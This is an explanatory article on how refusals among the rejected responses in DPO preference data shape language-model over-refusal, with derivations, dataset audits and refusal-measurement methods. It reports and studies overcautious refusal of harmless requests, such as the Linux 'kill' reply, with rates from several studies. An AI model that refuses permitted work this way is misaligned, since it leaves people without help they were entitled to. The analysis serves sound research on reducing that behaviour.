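# How refusals among the rejected answers in preference data affect over-refusal

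## Preference pairs, refusals and over-refusal

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with loosely related web text. Developers first train it to reproduce good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then, in preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. This stage can fix or worsen over-refusal, the tendency to decline harmless requests that the model could have carried out. Some of the better answers and some of the worse ones in the training data are refusals, and developers can change how many of each there are.

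### How a preference pair works

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A developer collects responses to the prompt, usually by sampling them from one or more models, and has a person or another model judge them. The response judged better becomes the chosen one, and training makes it more likely relative to the rejected one. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a strong model now does the judging in most of the popular datasets. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. With this approach, the number of refusals among the rejected responses depends largely on how often the small model refuses.

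Around 2023, asking how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) became a stock test of chat models. Lambert reproduces a reply that begins "I cannot provide instructions or advice on how to harm or destroy Linux processes" and recommends reading the documentation instead, though it later lists the `kill` command among some useful tools. A developer could make a preference pair by using this reply as the rejected response and writing a plain answer as the chosen one, which would say to find the process number with `ps` and then run `kill` followed by that number. The pair records only that the plain answer is the better of the two.

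Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used way to train on such pairs. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\operatorname{average}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_c-\beta\Delta_r)\big],\qquad \Delta_c=\log\frac{p(y_c)}{q(y_c)},\quad \Delta_r=\log\frac{p(y_r)}{q(y_r)}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected response, and the average is over all pairs in the dataset. The model in training assigns probability $p(y)$ to response $y$ after the pair's prompt, and the reference model, a frozen copy from the start of training, assigns it $q(y)$. $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ therefore measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much training has changed the probability of each response. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets $\beta$, a positive number; a larger $\beta$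 keeps the model closer to the reference.

The formula is derived from an older, more laborious procedure. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the judges' preferences, assuming that the probability of preferring one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores (the Bradley-Terry model). They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high scores, with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the need for a separate reward model. For the model that does best under the penalised objective, the score of a response equals $\beta$ times its $\Delta$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving $\beta\Delta_c-\beta\Delta_r$, the quantity inside the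 DPO loss. The loss therefore compares responses only with other responses to the same prompt.

The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3, the difference $\beta\Delta_c-\beta\Delta_r$ is 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.47. The loss would be the same if training lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 6. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that the loss can fall whatever the probability of the chosen response, and that both probabilities can fall together. Any probability that the two responses lose has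 to go to other responses, which may include refusals.

### What counts as a refusal, and when it is a mistake

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks, either for safety or because the model lacks the knowledge. An IDK response ("I don't know") is a refusal that says the model does not know the answer. Many researchers prefer the word "abstention". *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats "I don't know" as one way of expressing it. The survey also counts cautious answers with a disclaimer, and partial abstentions in which the model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess.

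Wen and colleagues give three grounds on which a system should abstain: no one could answer the question, the model has too little confidence in its own answer, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. Refusals based on values are safety refusals, and the rest are knowledge refusals, which usually take the form of an "I don't know" (IDK) response.

Over-refusal means refusing a prompt that the model should and could have answered, so refusing a harmful request doesn't count. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) contrast correctly refusing a request for a guide to hacking a government database with mistakenly refusing a legitimate task that contains alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". Another of their prompts asks the model to decrypt a short Caesar cipher, which decrypts to "whole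 but though red wine". Deciding what counts as over-refusal takes some judgement. They include refusing to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home, and not everyone who writes safety policies would agree.

"Could" excludes questions beyond the model's knowledge. An answerable prompt is a harmless prompt whose answer the model knows or can find in the material supplied with it, so whether a prompt is answerable depends partly on the model. For example, a large model may be over-refusing if it replies "I don't know" when asked for an obscure historical date, but the same reply is accurate from a small model that doesn't know the date.

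### Whether safety and knowledge refusals share machinery

If knowledge-based and safety-based refusals share an internal mechanism, preference pairs that discourage one could also discourage the other. Son, Kim and colleagues looked for such a mechanism in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (September 2026), using 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in each set asks about something fictional or unverifiable, so the model should admit that it does not know. Another asks for something sensitive in nearly the same words. The other two are harmless, answerable counterparts, one for each of these prompts.

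The researchers recorded activations (the numbers a network computes at each layer) at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and a version of each that they had trained further to refuse on both grounds. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the answerable twins from the average on the prompts that call for refusal. The difference is a direction in activation space that points from answering to refusing.

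The two directions largely coincide. At the layer where they agree best, their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. A simple classifier trained to separate the sensitive prompts from their harmless counterparts also sorted the knowledge prompts correctly 80 to 86% of the time, but one trained on the knowledge prompts was correct only 58 to 63% of the time on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal differ mainly in the last layers, with words like "presently" appearing for knowledge refusals and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that a shared component determines that the model will refuse and later layers add the reason.

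For over-refusal, the behavioural results that Son and colleagues gathered while choosing which models to analyse are probably more informative. After being trained only to decline questions beyond its knowledge, Llama refused 60% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of exaggerated safety behaviour, up from 26%. Qwen's rate rose from 35% to 55%, but Gemma's fell from 83% to 69%. Training only for safety raised the share of trivia questions refused from 17% to 32% in Llama, from 25% to 40% in Qwen and from 12% to 42% in Gemma, and all three gave fewer correct answers. All of this training was SFT, with no rejected responses, so the results show that training one kind of refusal can increase the other, but not what training on preference pairs would do. The 213 sets are also unusually clean cases, because the researchers kept only those on which all six models refused and answered as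 intended.

Mistaken safety refusals may differ from correct ones in the model's internal activations. Maskey and colleagues found that a single direction accounts well for refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas the direction for over-refusals changes with the task. When they removed the harmful-request direction from the activations, correct refusals fell by more than over-refusals did. Broad interventions may therefore weaken correct refusals more than they reduce over-refusal. Training on preference pairs could be more selective because each pair is tied to a particular prompt, but the experiment does not show that it is.

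### Three uses of "reject"

In a preference pair, the rejected response is the one the judge marked as worse, whether it is a refusal, a wrong answer, a harmful answer or just a clumsy one. A refusal can also be the chosen response. Some authors, however, write "reject" or "rejection" to mean a model's refusal of a prompt. For example, FalseReject, the dataset used for the safety training in the study by Son and colleagues, addresses models' wrongful refusals of safe prompts.

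In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, the developer has the model write several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and fine-tunes the original model on the best ones. The discarded responses, including any refusals, never enter the loss, whereas DPO would train the model away from a rejected refusal.

### The main pair types

A pair type is the combination of the kind of prompt, the kind of chosen response and the kind of rejected response. These are the ones that matter most for over-refusal, with short examples (invented, apart from the prompts about Linux and the government database):

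| Pair type | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer over refusal | How do I kill a Linux process? | Find its number with `ps`, then run `kill` and the number. | I cannot advise on harming processes. |
| Answer over wrong answer | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. | Sydney. |
| Refusal over wrong answer | How many people in Ghent own a red bicycle? | I don't know. | 14,200. |
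| Refusal over harmful answer | Write a guide for hacking into a government database. | I can't help with breaking into a system. | A working guide. |
| Refusal over refusal | Write a guide for hacking into a government database. | I can't help with that, but I can explain how to report a security flaw. | No. |

Whether a pair teaches a good lesson can depend on the prompt and on what the model knows. Preferring "I don't know" to "Sydney" is reasonable for a model that doesn't know the capital of Australia, but for a model that does, it favours an over-refusal. Preferring one refusal to another on the Linux prompt would teach the model a preferred way to decline something it should have answered.

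A real dataset mixes these types. Its rejected-response distribution is the share of refusals, wrong answers, harmful answers and other kinds among the rejected responses, for each kind of prompt. Developers have good reason to look at it. Lambert argues that blaming the training method for replies like the Linux one is inaccurate, because the method worked together with the developers' choices about data, and the system prompt also had an influence. He says the accepted remedy is to change the training data. Wen and colleagues judged in 2024 that preference tuning can reduce the over-refusal that SFT causes, but may still lead to over-refusal if the reward model overemphasises safety or the preference data favour abstention. Neither account separates the effect of the rejected responses from that of the rest of the data.

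To isolate the effect of rejected refusals, one could train two copies of a model on the same answerable prompts, with the same correct answers as the chosen responses. The rejected responses would be refusals for one copy and wrong answers for the other, such as advice to delete the program's files for the Linux prompt. In the first copy, the loss falls as refusing becomes less likely relative to answering. The second copy sees no refusals in its pairs, so its chance of refusing can change only as a side effect. Comparing the two would show how the kind of rejected response affects both over-refusal and the refusals that ought to stay.

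## How the rejected responses and the resulting over-refusal are measured

To find out how rejected refusals affected a model, a researcher has to measure what kinds of responses the training pairs marked as worse and how often the trained model refuses prompts it could have answered. Both measurements depend on labels, and some labelling mistakes affect both. For example, a program that counts hedged answers as refusals will overestimate the number of refusals in both the training data and the model's output.

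### Auditing a preference dataset

An audit should begin by labelling each prompt for harm, because a refusal that is a mistake on one prompt is correct on another. People or a classifier can assign the labels, following a written policy. Agreement between classifiers can overstate their accuracy, because related models may share mistakes. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had pairs of models judge whether a fully cooperative answer to a prompt would contain something usable, such as a procedure or a script, or only an opinion or explanation. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts, but a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI agreed on only 75.9% of 399 cases. Those 399 cases were probably harder to label, since a model had sometimes refused and sometimes complied in each, so the gap may reflect harder cases as well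 as shared mistakes.

For a harmless question, the auditor must also check whether the model knows the answer. One way is to sample ten answers from the reference model, compare them with a known correct answer, and call the question answerable if at least seven are right. This threshold is a choice, and an estimate from ten samples is quite noisy. A question that the model gets right half the time has a 17% chance of reaching the threshold, and one that it gets right 70% of the time has a 35% chance of missing it. Labeling a middle band as uncertain is safer than forcing every question into one of the two groups.

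The sampling prompt should also require the model to attempt an answer. If the model may reply "I don't know" and the auditor counts that reply as a miss, questions that the model could answer but habitually declines will be labeled "unanswerable", and the audit will miss the over-refusal. Checking only whether the ten answers agree isn't enough either, because a model can give the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney", all ten times.

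When a prompt comes with documents, judging a refusal requires checking whether they contain the answer. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and the model is supposed to answer from them. They call a question answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, even if they don't support all of it. To check for support, they search the documents for the text of the answer, then use a second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to check whether the matching passage supports the answer. For example, the reference answer to one question, how many state parks Virginia has, is 38. The text search alone would count this question as answerable because a retrieved passage mentions 38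 miles of the Appalachian Trail.

The second check reduced the number of questions counted as answerable from 586 to 295, out of 1,000 test questions from QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with lists of answers. Refusing any of the 291 questions it removed is correct with the check but an over-refusal without it.

With the prompts labelled, the auditor labels both responses in each pair as a refusal, a correct answer, a wrong answer, a harmful answer or something else, preferably without knowing which one the dataset marks as chosen. For pairs of two refusals, it is also worth recording how similar they are. Counting the combinations then gives the number of pairs of each type. Here are the counts for two invented datasets of 1,000 pairs:

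| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answerable | Correct answer | Refusal | 300 | 0 |
| Harmless, answerable | Correct answer | Wrong answer | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful | Refusal | Harmful answer | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful | Better refusal | Worse refusal | 0 | 300 |

Refusals make up 30% of the rejected responses in both sets. In set A, all of the refusals are on harmless prompts, where they make up 43% of the rejected responses. In set B, they are all on harmful prompts, where they make up half of the rejected responses.

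Under DPO, the 300 pairs that differ train the model to do different things. In set A, the loss on these pairs falls as the model becomes less likely to refuse relative to answering. In set B, it falls as one wording of a refusal becomes more likely relative to another, which can happen while the total chance of refusing stays the same. Set B also has 600 refusals among its chosen responses, against 300 in set A. If a model trained on set B refused more, the chosen refusals could be responsible, so comparing two sets with the same overall share of rejected refusals would still not isolate the effect of the rejected side.

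### The pool behind Trust-Align

Few papers give enough detail for such a count. Song and colleagues do so for the pool from which they built Trust-Align, a preference dataset meant to teach models to answer from documents, cite them properly and decline when the documents fall short. To collect rejected responses, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on three question-answering datasets and ran it on 69,503 combinations of a question and a set of documents. Some combinations contained the answer, while others contained only similar-looking, irrelevant passages. The model made no error on 28,518 of them. The other 40,985 responses were faulty:

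| Fault | Responses | Share of faulty responses | Resulting pair type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused an answerable question | 8,786 | 21.4% | Answer over refusal |
| Answered an unanswerable question | 13,067 | 31.9% | Refusal over unsupported answer |
| Answered an answerable question badly | 19,132 | 46.7% | Answer over flawed answer |

The last row covers three errors that often occur together. Inaccurate or missing claims appeared in 14,783 responses, redundant citations in 12,656, and citations that did not support the text in 9,592. That is 37,031 errors in 19,132 responses, or nearly two each. The three rows of the table sum exactly to 40,985, so they do not overlap.

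Refusals made up 31.5% of the 27,918 faulty responses to answerable questions, a figure that is more informative about over-refusal than their overall share of 21.4%. None of the faulty responses to unanswerable questions were refusals, because the researchers supplied a standard refusal as the chosen response to those questions. The pool therefore contains 13,067 pairs that favour a refusal over an answer and 8,786 that favour an answer over a refusal.

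Song and colleagues did not train on the whole pool. They gave each faulty response a severity score

$$e=\sum_i w_i e_i$$

where $e_i$ measures how badly the response commits error $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that error. An unwarranted refusal has a weight of 0.50, as does an answer to an unanswerable question, and for both of these $e_i$ is simply 1 if the error is present. The weights are 0.40 for inaccurate claims, 0.34 for redundant citations and 0.26 for unsupportive ones, and here $e_i$ can take any value from 0 to 1. (These last three weights match each error's share of the 37,031.) The researchers then kept the top half by severity, among answerable and unanswerable questions alike, which left about 19,000 pairs.

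This selection could have considerably changed the mix of refusals and flawed answers. If refusals carry no other error, as the counts imply, every unwarranted refusal scores exactly 0.50. A flawed answer can score up to 1.00, though one that misses every claim and has perfect citations scores only 0.40. Half of the 27,918 faulty responses to answerable questions is 13,959. If at least that many flawed answers scored above 0.50, no refusals were selected. If fewer than about 5,200 did, all 8,786 refusals were selected and made up 63% of the rejected responses on answerable questions. The counts for the pool are consistent with either extreme or anything between, so the share of refusals in the data that trained the models can be found only by counting the selected pairs, and 21.4% should not be quoted as that share.

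Changing the cut-off would not isolate the effect of the mix either, because a stricter cut changes both the number of pairs and their composition. Song and colleagues found that keeping only the top quarter of pairs gave Llama-3-8B its best overall scores on two of three benchmarks, but that result does not separate the two effects.

### Telling a refusal from an answer

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but many of the matches can be false. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) searched four training corpora of 51,760 responses each for typical refusal openings and inspected all 324 matches by hand. Only 57, or 17.6%, were refusals. About half of the false matches hedged and then answered. Most of the rest were quoted dialogue, phrases that belonged to the content, or instructions for role-play.

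That 17.6% doesn't carry over directly to preference data. Rath's corpora were for fine-tuning and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's responses) and contained almost no refusals, so false hits outnumbered the true ones even at a very low rate. The 267 false hits amount to about 1.3 per thousand responses. At that rate, a search through 1,000 rejected responses, 300 of them refusals, would produce about one false hit. The real rate would probably be higher, since preference datasets contain more sensitive prompts and therefore more hedging. A phrase search classifies the Linux reply that Lambert reproduces as a refusal, but a reader who notices the `kill` command further down might call it a poor partial answer.

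Phrase searches also miss refusals. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model was asked who killed the man in *Thelma and Louise* and replied at length that neither the film nor the search results gave a clear answer. Their phrase matcher counted this as an answer, but both GPT-4o and human readers counted it as a refusal. The researchers kept phrase matching for prompts that gave the model an exact sentence to use when declining, and used GPT-4o as the judge elsewhere.

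A longer list of phrases helps detect refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) started with a published list and added common openings by hand. They then added openings from each model's own refusals that a safety classifier had caught but the list had missed, keeping only those that rarely matched an answer. However, they used this list only for quick decisions during generation. To label refusals for their results, they used the majority vote of three classifier models.

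A panel of judge models still needs to be checked against human labels. Jordan used two judge models from companies other than the one that made the model being tested. Each judge saw only the request and the reply, and labelled the reply as complied, partial, refused or asking for clarification, based on what it delivered. One author then labelled 100 replies without seeing the judges' labels. Where the two judges agreed with each other, the author agreed with them on 91.0% of replies. This figure excludes the replies on which the judges disagreed, which are likely to be the hard ones, and it relies on one person's labels. Dropping disputed replies from a comparison would also be risky, because Jordan found them more often under some experimental conditions than others.

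An auditor who has hand-labelled a sample can correct for known errors. Let $s$ be the share of true refusals that the judge catches and $e$ the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. If the true share of refusals is $t$, the judge will report

$$f=st+e(1-t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{f-e}{s-e}.$$

With $s=0.9$ and $e=0.1$, the judge would count 340 refusals in either invented dataset, and the formula recovers the actual 300. The error is more misleading within a single row of the table. Set B has no rejected refusals on harmless prompts, yet this judge would flag 40 of the 400 wrong answers as refusals and so report 40 pairs that favour answering over refusing. The hand-labelled sample should therefore cover each kind of prompt separately. Harmless prompts with alarming words need the most attention, since hedged answers are probably most common there.

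### Measuring the probability of a refusal

Counting refusals in a model's output records only what it happened to write. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also compute how likely it was to refuse. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use the total probability that the model gives to a preset list $L$ of refusals:

$$R(x)=\sum_{y\in L}p(y\mid x)$$

The researchers tracked the probability of refusal for three prompts while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary instructions mixed with refusals of toxic prompts. For the ordinary prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms," this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, although the general quality of the model's answers held up. If the model always wrote its most likely response, a simple count would probably have shown no refusals. Three prompts are only an illustration,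 and because the measure adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, it misses refusals worded differently.

A second measure compares one refusal with one answer. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, define the refusal preference margin as

$$m=\log p(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)-\log p(y_{\text{helpful}}\mid x).$$

They use it to analyse how SFT on refusals of harmful prompts can push harmless prompts towards refusal, but it also fits DPO neatly. Take a pair in which the helpful answer is the chosen response and the refusal is the rejected one, and write $m_0$ for the margin under the reference model. Putting the definitions of $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ together gives

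$$\beta\Delta_c-\beta\Delta_r=\beta(m_0-m).$$

On an answer-over-refusal pair, then, the DPO loss depends only on how far the margin has fallen since training began.

A positive margin doesn't mean the model will refuse. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a long answer can score lower than a short refusal even if the model is confident at every step. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5. A refusal of 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a log-probability of about −8.3. The margin is +2.2, but the chance of that exact refusal is only about 1 in 4,000. Changes in the margin are easier to interpret because the two texts stay the same from one measurement to the next.

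The margin can also improve while the model becomes more likely to refuse, because DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, and some of the lost probability may shift to a refusal with different wording. Tracking $R(x)$ alongside the margin would reveal this if the new wording is on the list. Otherwise, detecting it requires sampling responses and labelling them.

### Over-refusal in the trained model

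The basic measure of behaviour is the over-refusal rate, the share of answerable prompts that the model refuses. Abstain recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and abstain precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Writing $o$ for the over-refusal rate, $r$ for abstain recall and $u$ for the share of test questions that are unanswerable,

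$$\text{abstain precision}=\frac{ur}{ur+(1-u)o}.$$

Precision therefore depends on the test set as well as on the model. Song and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B two worked examples and an instruction to decline if the documents were insufficient. The model answered none of the questions from QAMPARI or from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, so its over-refusal rate was 100% on both. Its precision equaled the share of unanswerable questions in each set, which was 70.5% for QAMPARI and 35.7% for ASQA. A model that refuses everything can thus have high abstain precision, so precision reported without the over-refusal rate does not show whether a model over-refuses.

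Combined scores can hide the same problem. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models could answer and altered the question or its supporting text, for instance by adding a contradiction or removing a key fact. The model should still answer after a mild alteration but decline after a stronger one. In the single-document version, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. About two-thirds of the items called for a refusal, so these rates imply that at most about 76% of its refusals were warranted (its abstain precision). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would still be nearly 85%. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on that version, 73.0%, though a refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason for it.

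Those results are for 2025 models. In August 2026, Jordan tested six current production models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a collection that included 5,914 benign prompts, mostly from established over-refusal benchmarks. The classic benchmarks were close to saturated, so they do little to distinguish such models. Smaller open models, which most preference-training experiments use, can still over-refuse often. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts, and all three then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely looked toxic.

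Production models still decline many requests outside the classic benchmarks. Jordan also wrote 60 questions that ask for a negative opinion about some class of real institutions, such as which one deserves a particular criticism. Asked directly, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 58.8% of the time, Opus 5 29.3% and Opus 4.8 only 3.7%. These aren't general over-refusal rates, because Jordan picked questions that Opus 5 had declined at least once in four tries, counted partial answers as failures to comply, and chose a subject on which some developers may want their models to stay neutral. When a harmless factual question came first in the conversation, compliance fell on all nine models in this part of the study, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Most benchmarks send each prompt on its own, so they don't measure this effect.

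The format of the test can matter even more. Rath fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, on data in which 7% of the examples taught it to pick an "unknown" option. The model then got 75% of multiple-choice science questions right. When Rath added the option "Cannot be determined", which was never correct, the model chose it 95% of the time and got 4% right. Testing in only one of the two formats would have made the model appear either never to over-refuse or to do so almost always. Rath used SFT with no rejected responses, so this is evidence about measurement rather than about preference pairs.

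Random sampling also adds noise. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick unlikely ones. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models refused when always choosing the most likely token, then sampled new responses at a high temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the new responses were still refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts got at least one coherent response that did not refuse in ten samples.

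Rath gave models ambiguous questions about people, where the right choice was "unknown", and ran the same untrained model more than once. Some models' refusals were unstable even at a low temperature of 0.3. In OLMo-2-1B, 27% of the refusals in one run became stereotyped answers in another, compared with under 1% in two models that refused more reliably. Rath therefore subtracts this background rate before attributing a lost refusal to training. The same precaution makes sense for over-refusal, since random sampling alone may explain why a model refuses a prompt before DPO and answers it afterwards.

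Finally, some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than the model. Companies that sell access to a model often use such a classifier, which can block a prompt before the model responds. Jordan logged these blocks separately. Anyone who collects preference pairs through such a service should do the same, because a blocked request can otherwise enter the dataset as a rejected refusal that the model never wrote and may have been very unlikely to write. The blocks also raise the over-refusal rate that users experience, and preference training on the model won't reduce that part of the rate.

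## How a rejected refusal changes the chance of refusing

The gradient of the DPO loss gives the direction in which each preference pair changes the model, so it links the number of pairs of each type to the over-refusal rate. For a single prompt, simple arithmetic gives the effect of each pair type. Across a dataset, the effect also depends on how much a change learned on one prompt carries over to others, which only experiments can establish.

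### The gradient for one pair

Let $d=\beta\Delta_c-\beta\Delta_r$, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$. Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $-\sigma(-d)$. Training changes $d$ only through $\log p(y_c)$ and $\log p(y_r)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-d)\,\big[\nabla\log p(y_c)-\nabla\log p(y_r)\big]$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down.

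The factor $\sigma(-d)$ is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, 0.38 at $d=0.5$, and 0.05 at $d=3$. If training on other pairs has driven $d$ down to −2, the weight is 0.88. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get larger updates than pairs it already ranks correctly. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes this weighting as important because training without it could make the model degenerate.

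"Ranked correctly" here means relative to the reference model. Even if a model refuses the Linux prompt only once in a thousand tries, a pair that rejects the refusal starts with a weight of 0.5, just as it would if the model refused half the time. The weight also shrinks slowly. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap between the two log-probabilities must widen by 30 before $d$ reaches 3. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) warned that rejected responses that were improbable from the start may keep getting less likely throughout training, which could make other completions relatively more likely.

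### Three responses to one prompt

Imagine an answerable prompt to which a model can respond in only three ways: the correct answer, with probability 0.5, a wrong answer, with probability 0.3, and a refusal, with probability 0.2. Each response $k$ has a logit $z_k$, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the DPO gradient for the logit of every token in the two responses, but the three-response case is simpler. Raising $z_k$ changes $\log p_k$ at a rate of $1-p_k$ and the log-probability of every other response at a rate of $-p_k$. Subtracting the rejected response's rates from the chosen response's cancels the $p_k$ terms and leaves +1 for the chosen logit, −1 for the rejected logit and 0 for the third. A DPO step therefore raises the chosen logit and lowers the rejected one by equal amounts.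 In real text, this cancellation is exact only at the first token where the two responses differ, because after that the model is continuing two different texts. A refusal and an answer usually differ within the first few tokens.

Suppose training raises the chosen logit by 1 and lowers the rejected logit by 1. This multiplies the chosen response's probability by $e$ (about 2.718) and divides the rejected response's by $e$, after which all three are rescaled to sum to 1. When the pair prefers the answer to the refusal, the three numbers before rescaling are 1.359, 0.3 and 0.074. They sum to 1.733, so the refusal's new probability is 0.074/1.733, or about 0.04.

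| Pair type | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Answer over refusal | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Answer over wrong answer | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Refusal over wrong answer | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 in all three cases, so the loss does not show that one model refuses this prompt eleven times as often as another.

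Whatever the starting probabilities, rejecting the refusal lowers the chance of refusing, and choosing it raises that chance. When the pair contains no refusal, the chance of refusing can rise or fall, depending on the starting probabilities. The refusal's logit doesn't change, so its probability changes only because the other two logits do. In the table, the refusal's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.12 because the correct answer gains more probability than the wrong answer loses.

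If the model starts with a probability of 0.1 for the correct answer, 0.7 for the wrong one and 0.2 for refusing, the same shift raises the probability of refusing to 0.27. A small step raises this probability whenever the rejected answer is more probable than the chosen one. If the model usually gets the question wrong, the extra refusals may be warranted. But a chosen response can also be improbable because another model wrote it in an unfamiliar style, and then refusals could rise on a question the model can answer.

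The loss does not prevent this, because it does not constrain how probability moves among the other responses (*Gradient-Gated DPO*, 2026).

A model usually has several ways of refusing, and each preference pair includes only one of them as the rejected answer. If the 0.2 chance of refusing is split evenly between two wordings, preferring the answer to one of them lowers the total chance of refusing to about 0.08, compared with 0.04 when there was a single wording. The wording that wasn't in the pair accounts for nearly three-quarters of the remaining chance.

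### Many prompts and one refusal template

Unlike correct answers, refusals are often the same from prompt to prompt, since "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fits almost any request. Lowering the logit of "Sydney" on a question about Australia has little effect on a question about state parks in Virginia, but changing the shared refusal could affect both.

Let $k(x',x_i)$ be the share of a change on training prompt $x_i$ that carries over to prompt $x'$, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Let $a_i$ be +1 if pair $i$ chooses the template refusal, −1 if it rejects it, and 0 if it does neither or both. Early in training, the refusal's logit on prompt $x'$ moves by roughly

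$$\text{change}(x')=s\sum_i k(x',x_i)\,\sigma(-d_i)\,a_i$$

where $s$ is a step size. If every change carries over fully and all pairs have the same weight, the sum is proportional to the number of pairs that choose a refusal minus the number that reject one.

Of the two invented datasets described earlier, set A has a net count of 0 because it has 300 chosen refusals on harmful prompts and 300 rejected refusals on harmless prompts. Set B has a net count of +300 because a refusal is chosen over a harmful answer in 300 pairs, and the pairs with two refusals add nothing to the count.

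Full carry-over is an extreme assumption. If changes instead carry over fully between prompts of the same kind but only by half between harmful and harmless prompts, the net count on harmless prompts is −150 for set A and +150 for set B. On harmful prompts it is +150 for set A and +300 for set B. Set A lowers the refusal logit on harmless prompts for any carry-over between the two kinds below 1, while set B raises it for any carry-over above 0. However, set A also pushes less strongly towards refusing harmful requests.

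By the same rule, over-refusal is likely when the rejected responses are all wrong or harmful answers and many of the chosen ones are refusals. Every pair that changes the refusal logit then raises it. Pairs that prefer a correct answer to a wrong one counteract this only indirectly, by making the correct answer more likely. In the three-response example, such a pair lowered the probability of refusal from 0.20 to 0.12. If other pairs then raise the refusal logit on that prompt by 0.61, the probability returns to 0.20, and any larger rise makes the model refuse more than it did before training. If the first pair had rejected the refusal instead, the logit would have to rise by 1.73 to bring the probability back to 0.20.

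The weights become unequal during training, which makes rejected refusals more useful than their count suggests. Suppose that carry-over has raised the refusal logit by 10 everywhere, other logits have not moved, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A pair that chooses a refusal now has $d=1$ and a weight of 0.27, while a pair that rejects one has $d=-1$ and a weight of 0.73. Each rejected refusal then pushes 2.7 times as hard as each chosen one. Rejected refusals therefore counteract over-refusal more strongly as it grows, and a dataset without them lacks this correction. The net count describes only the initial push, not where training settles.

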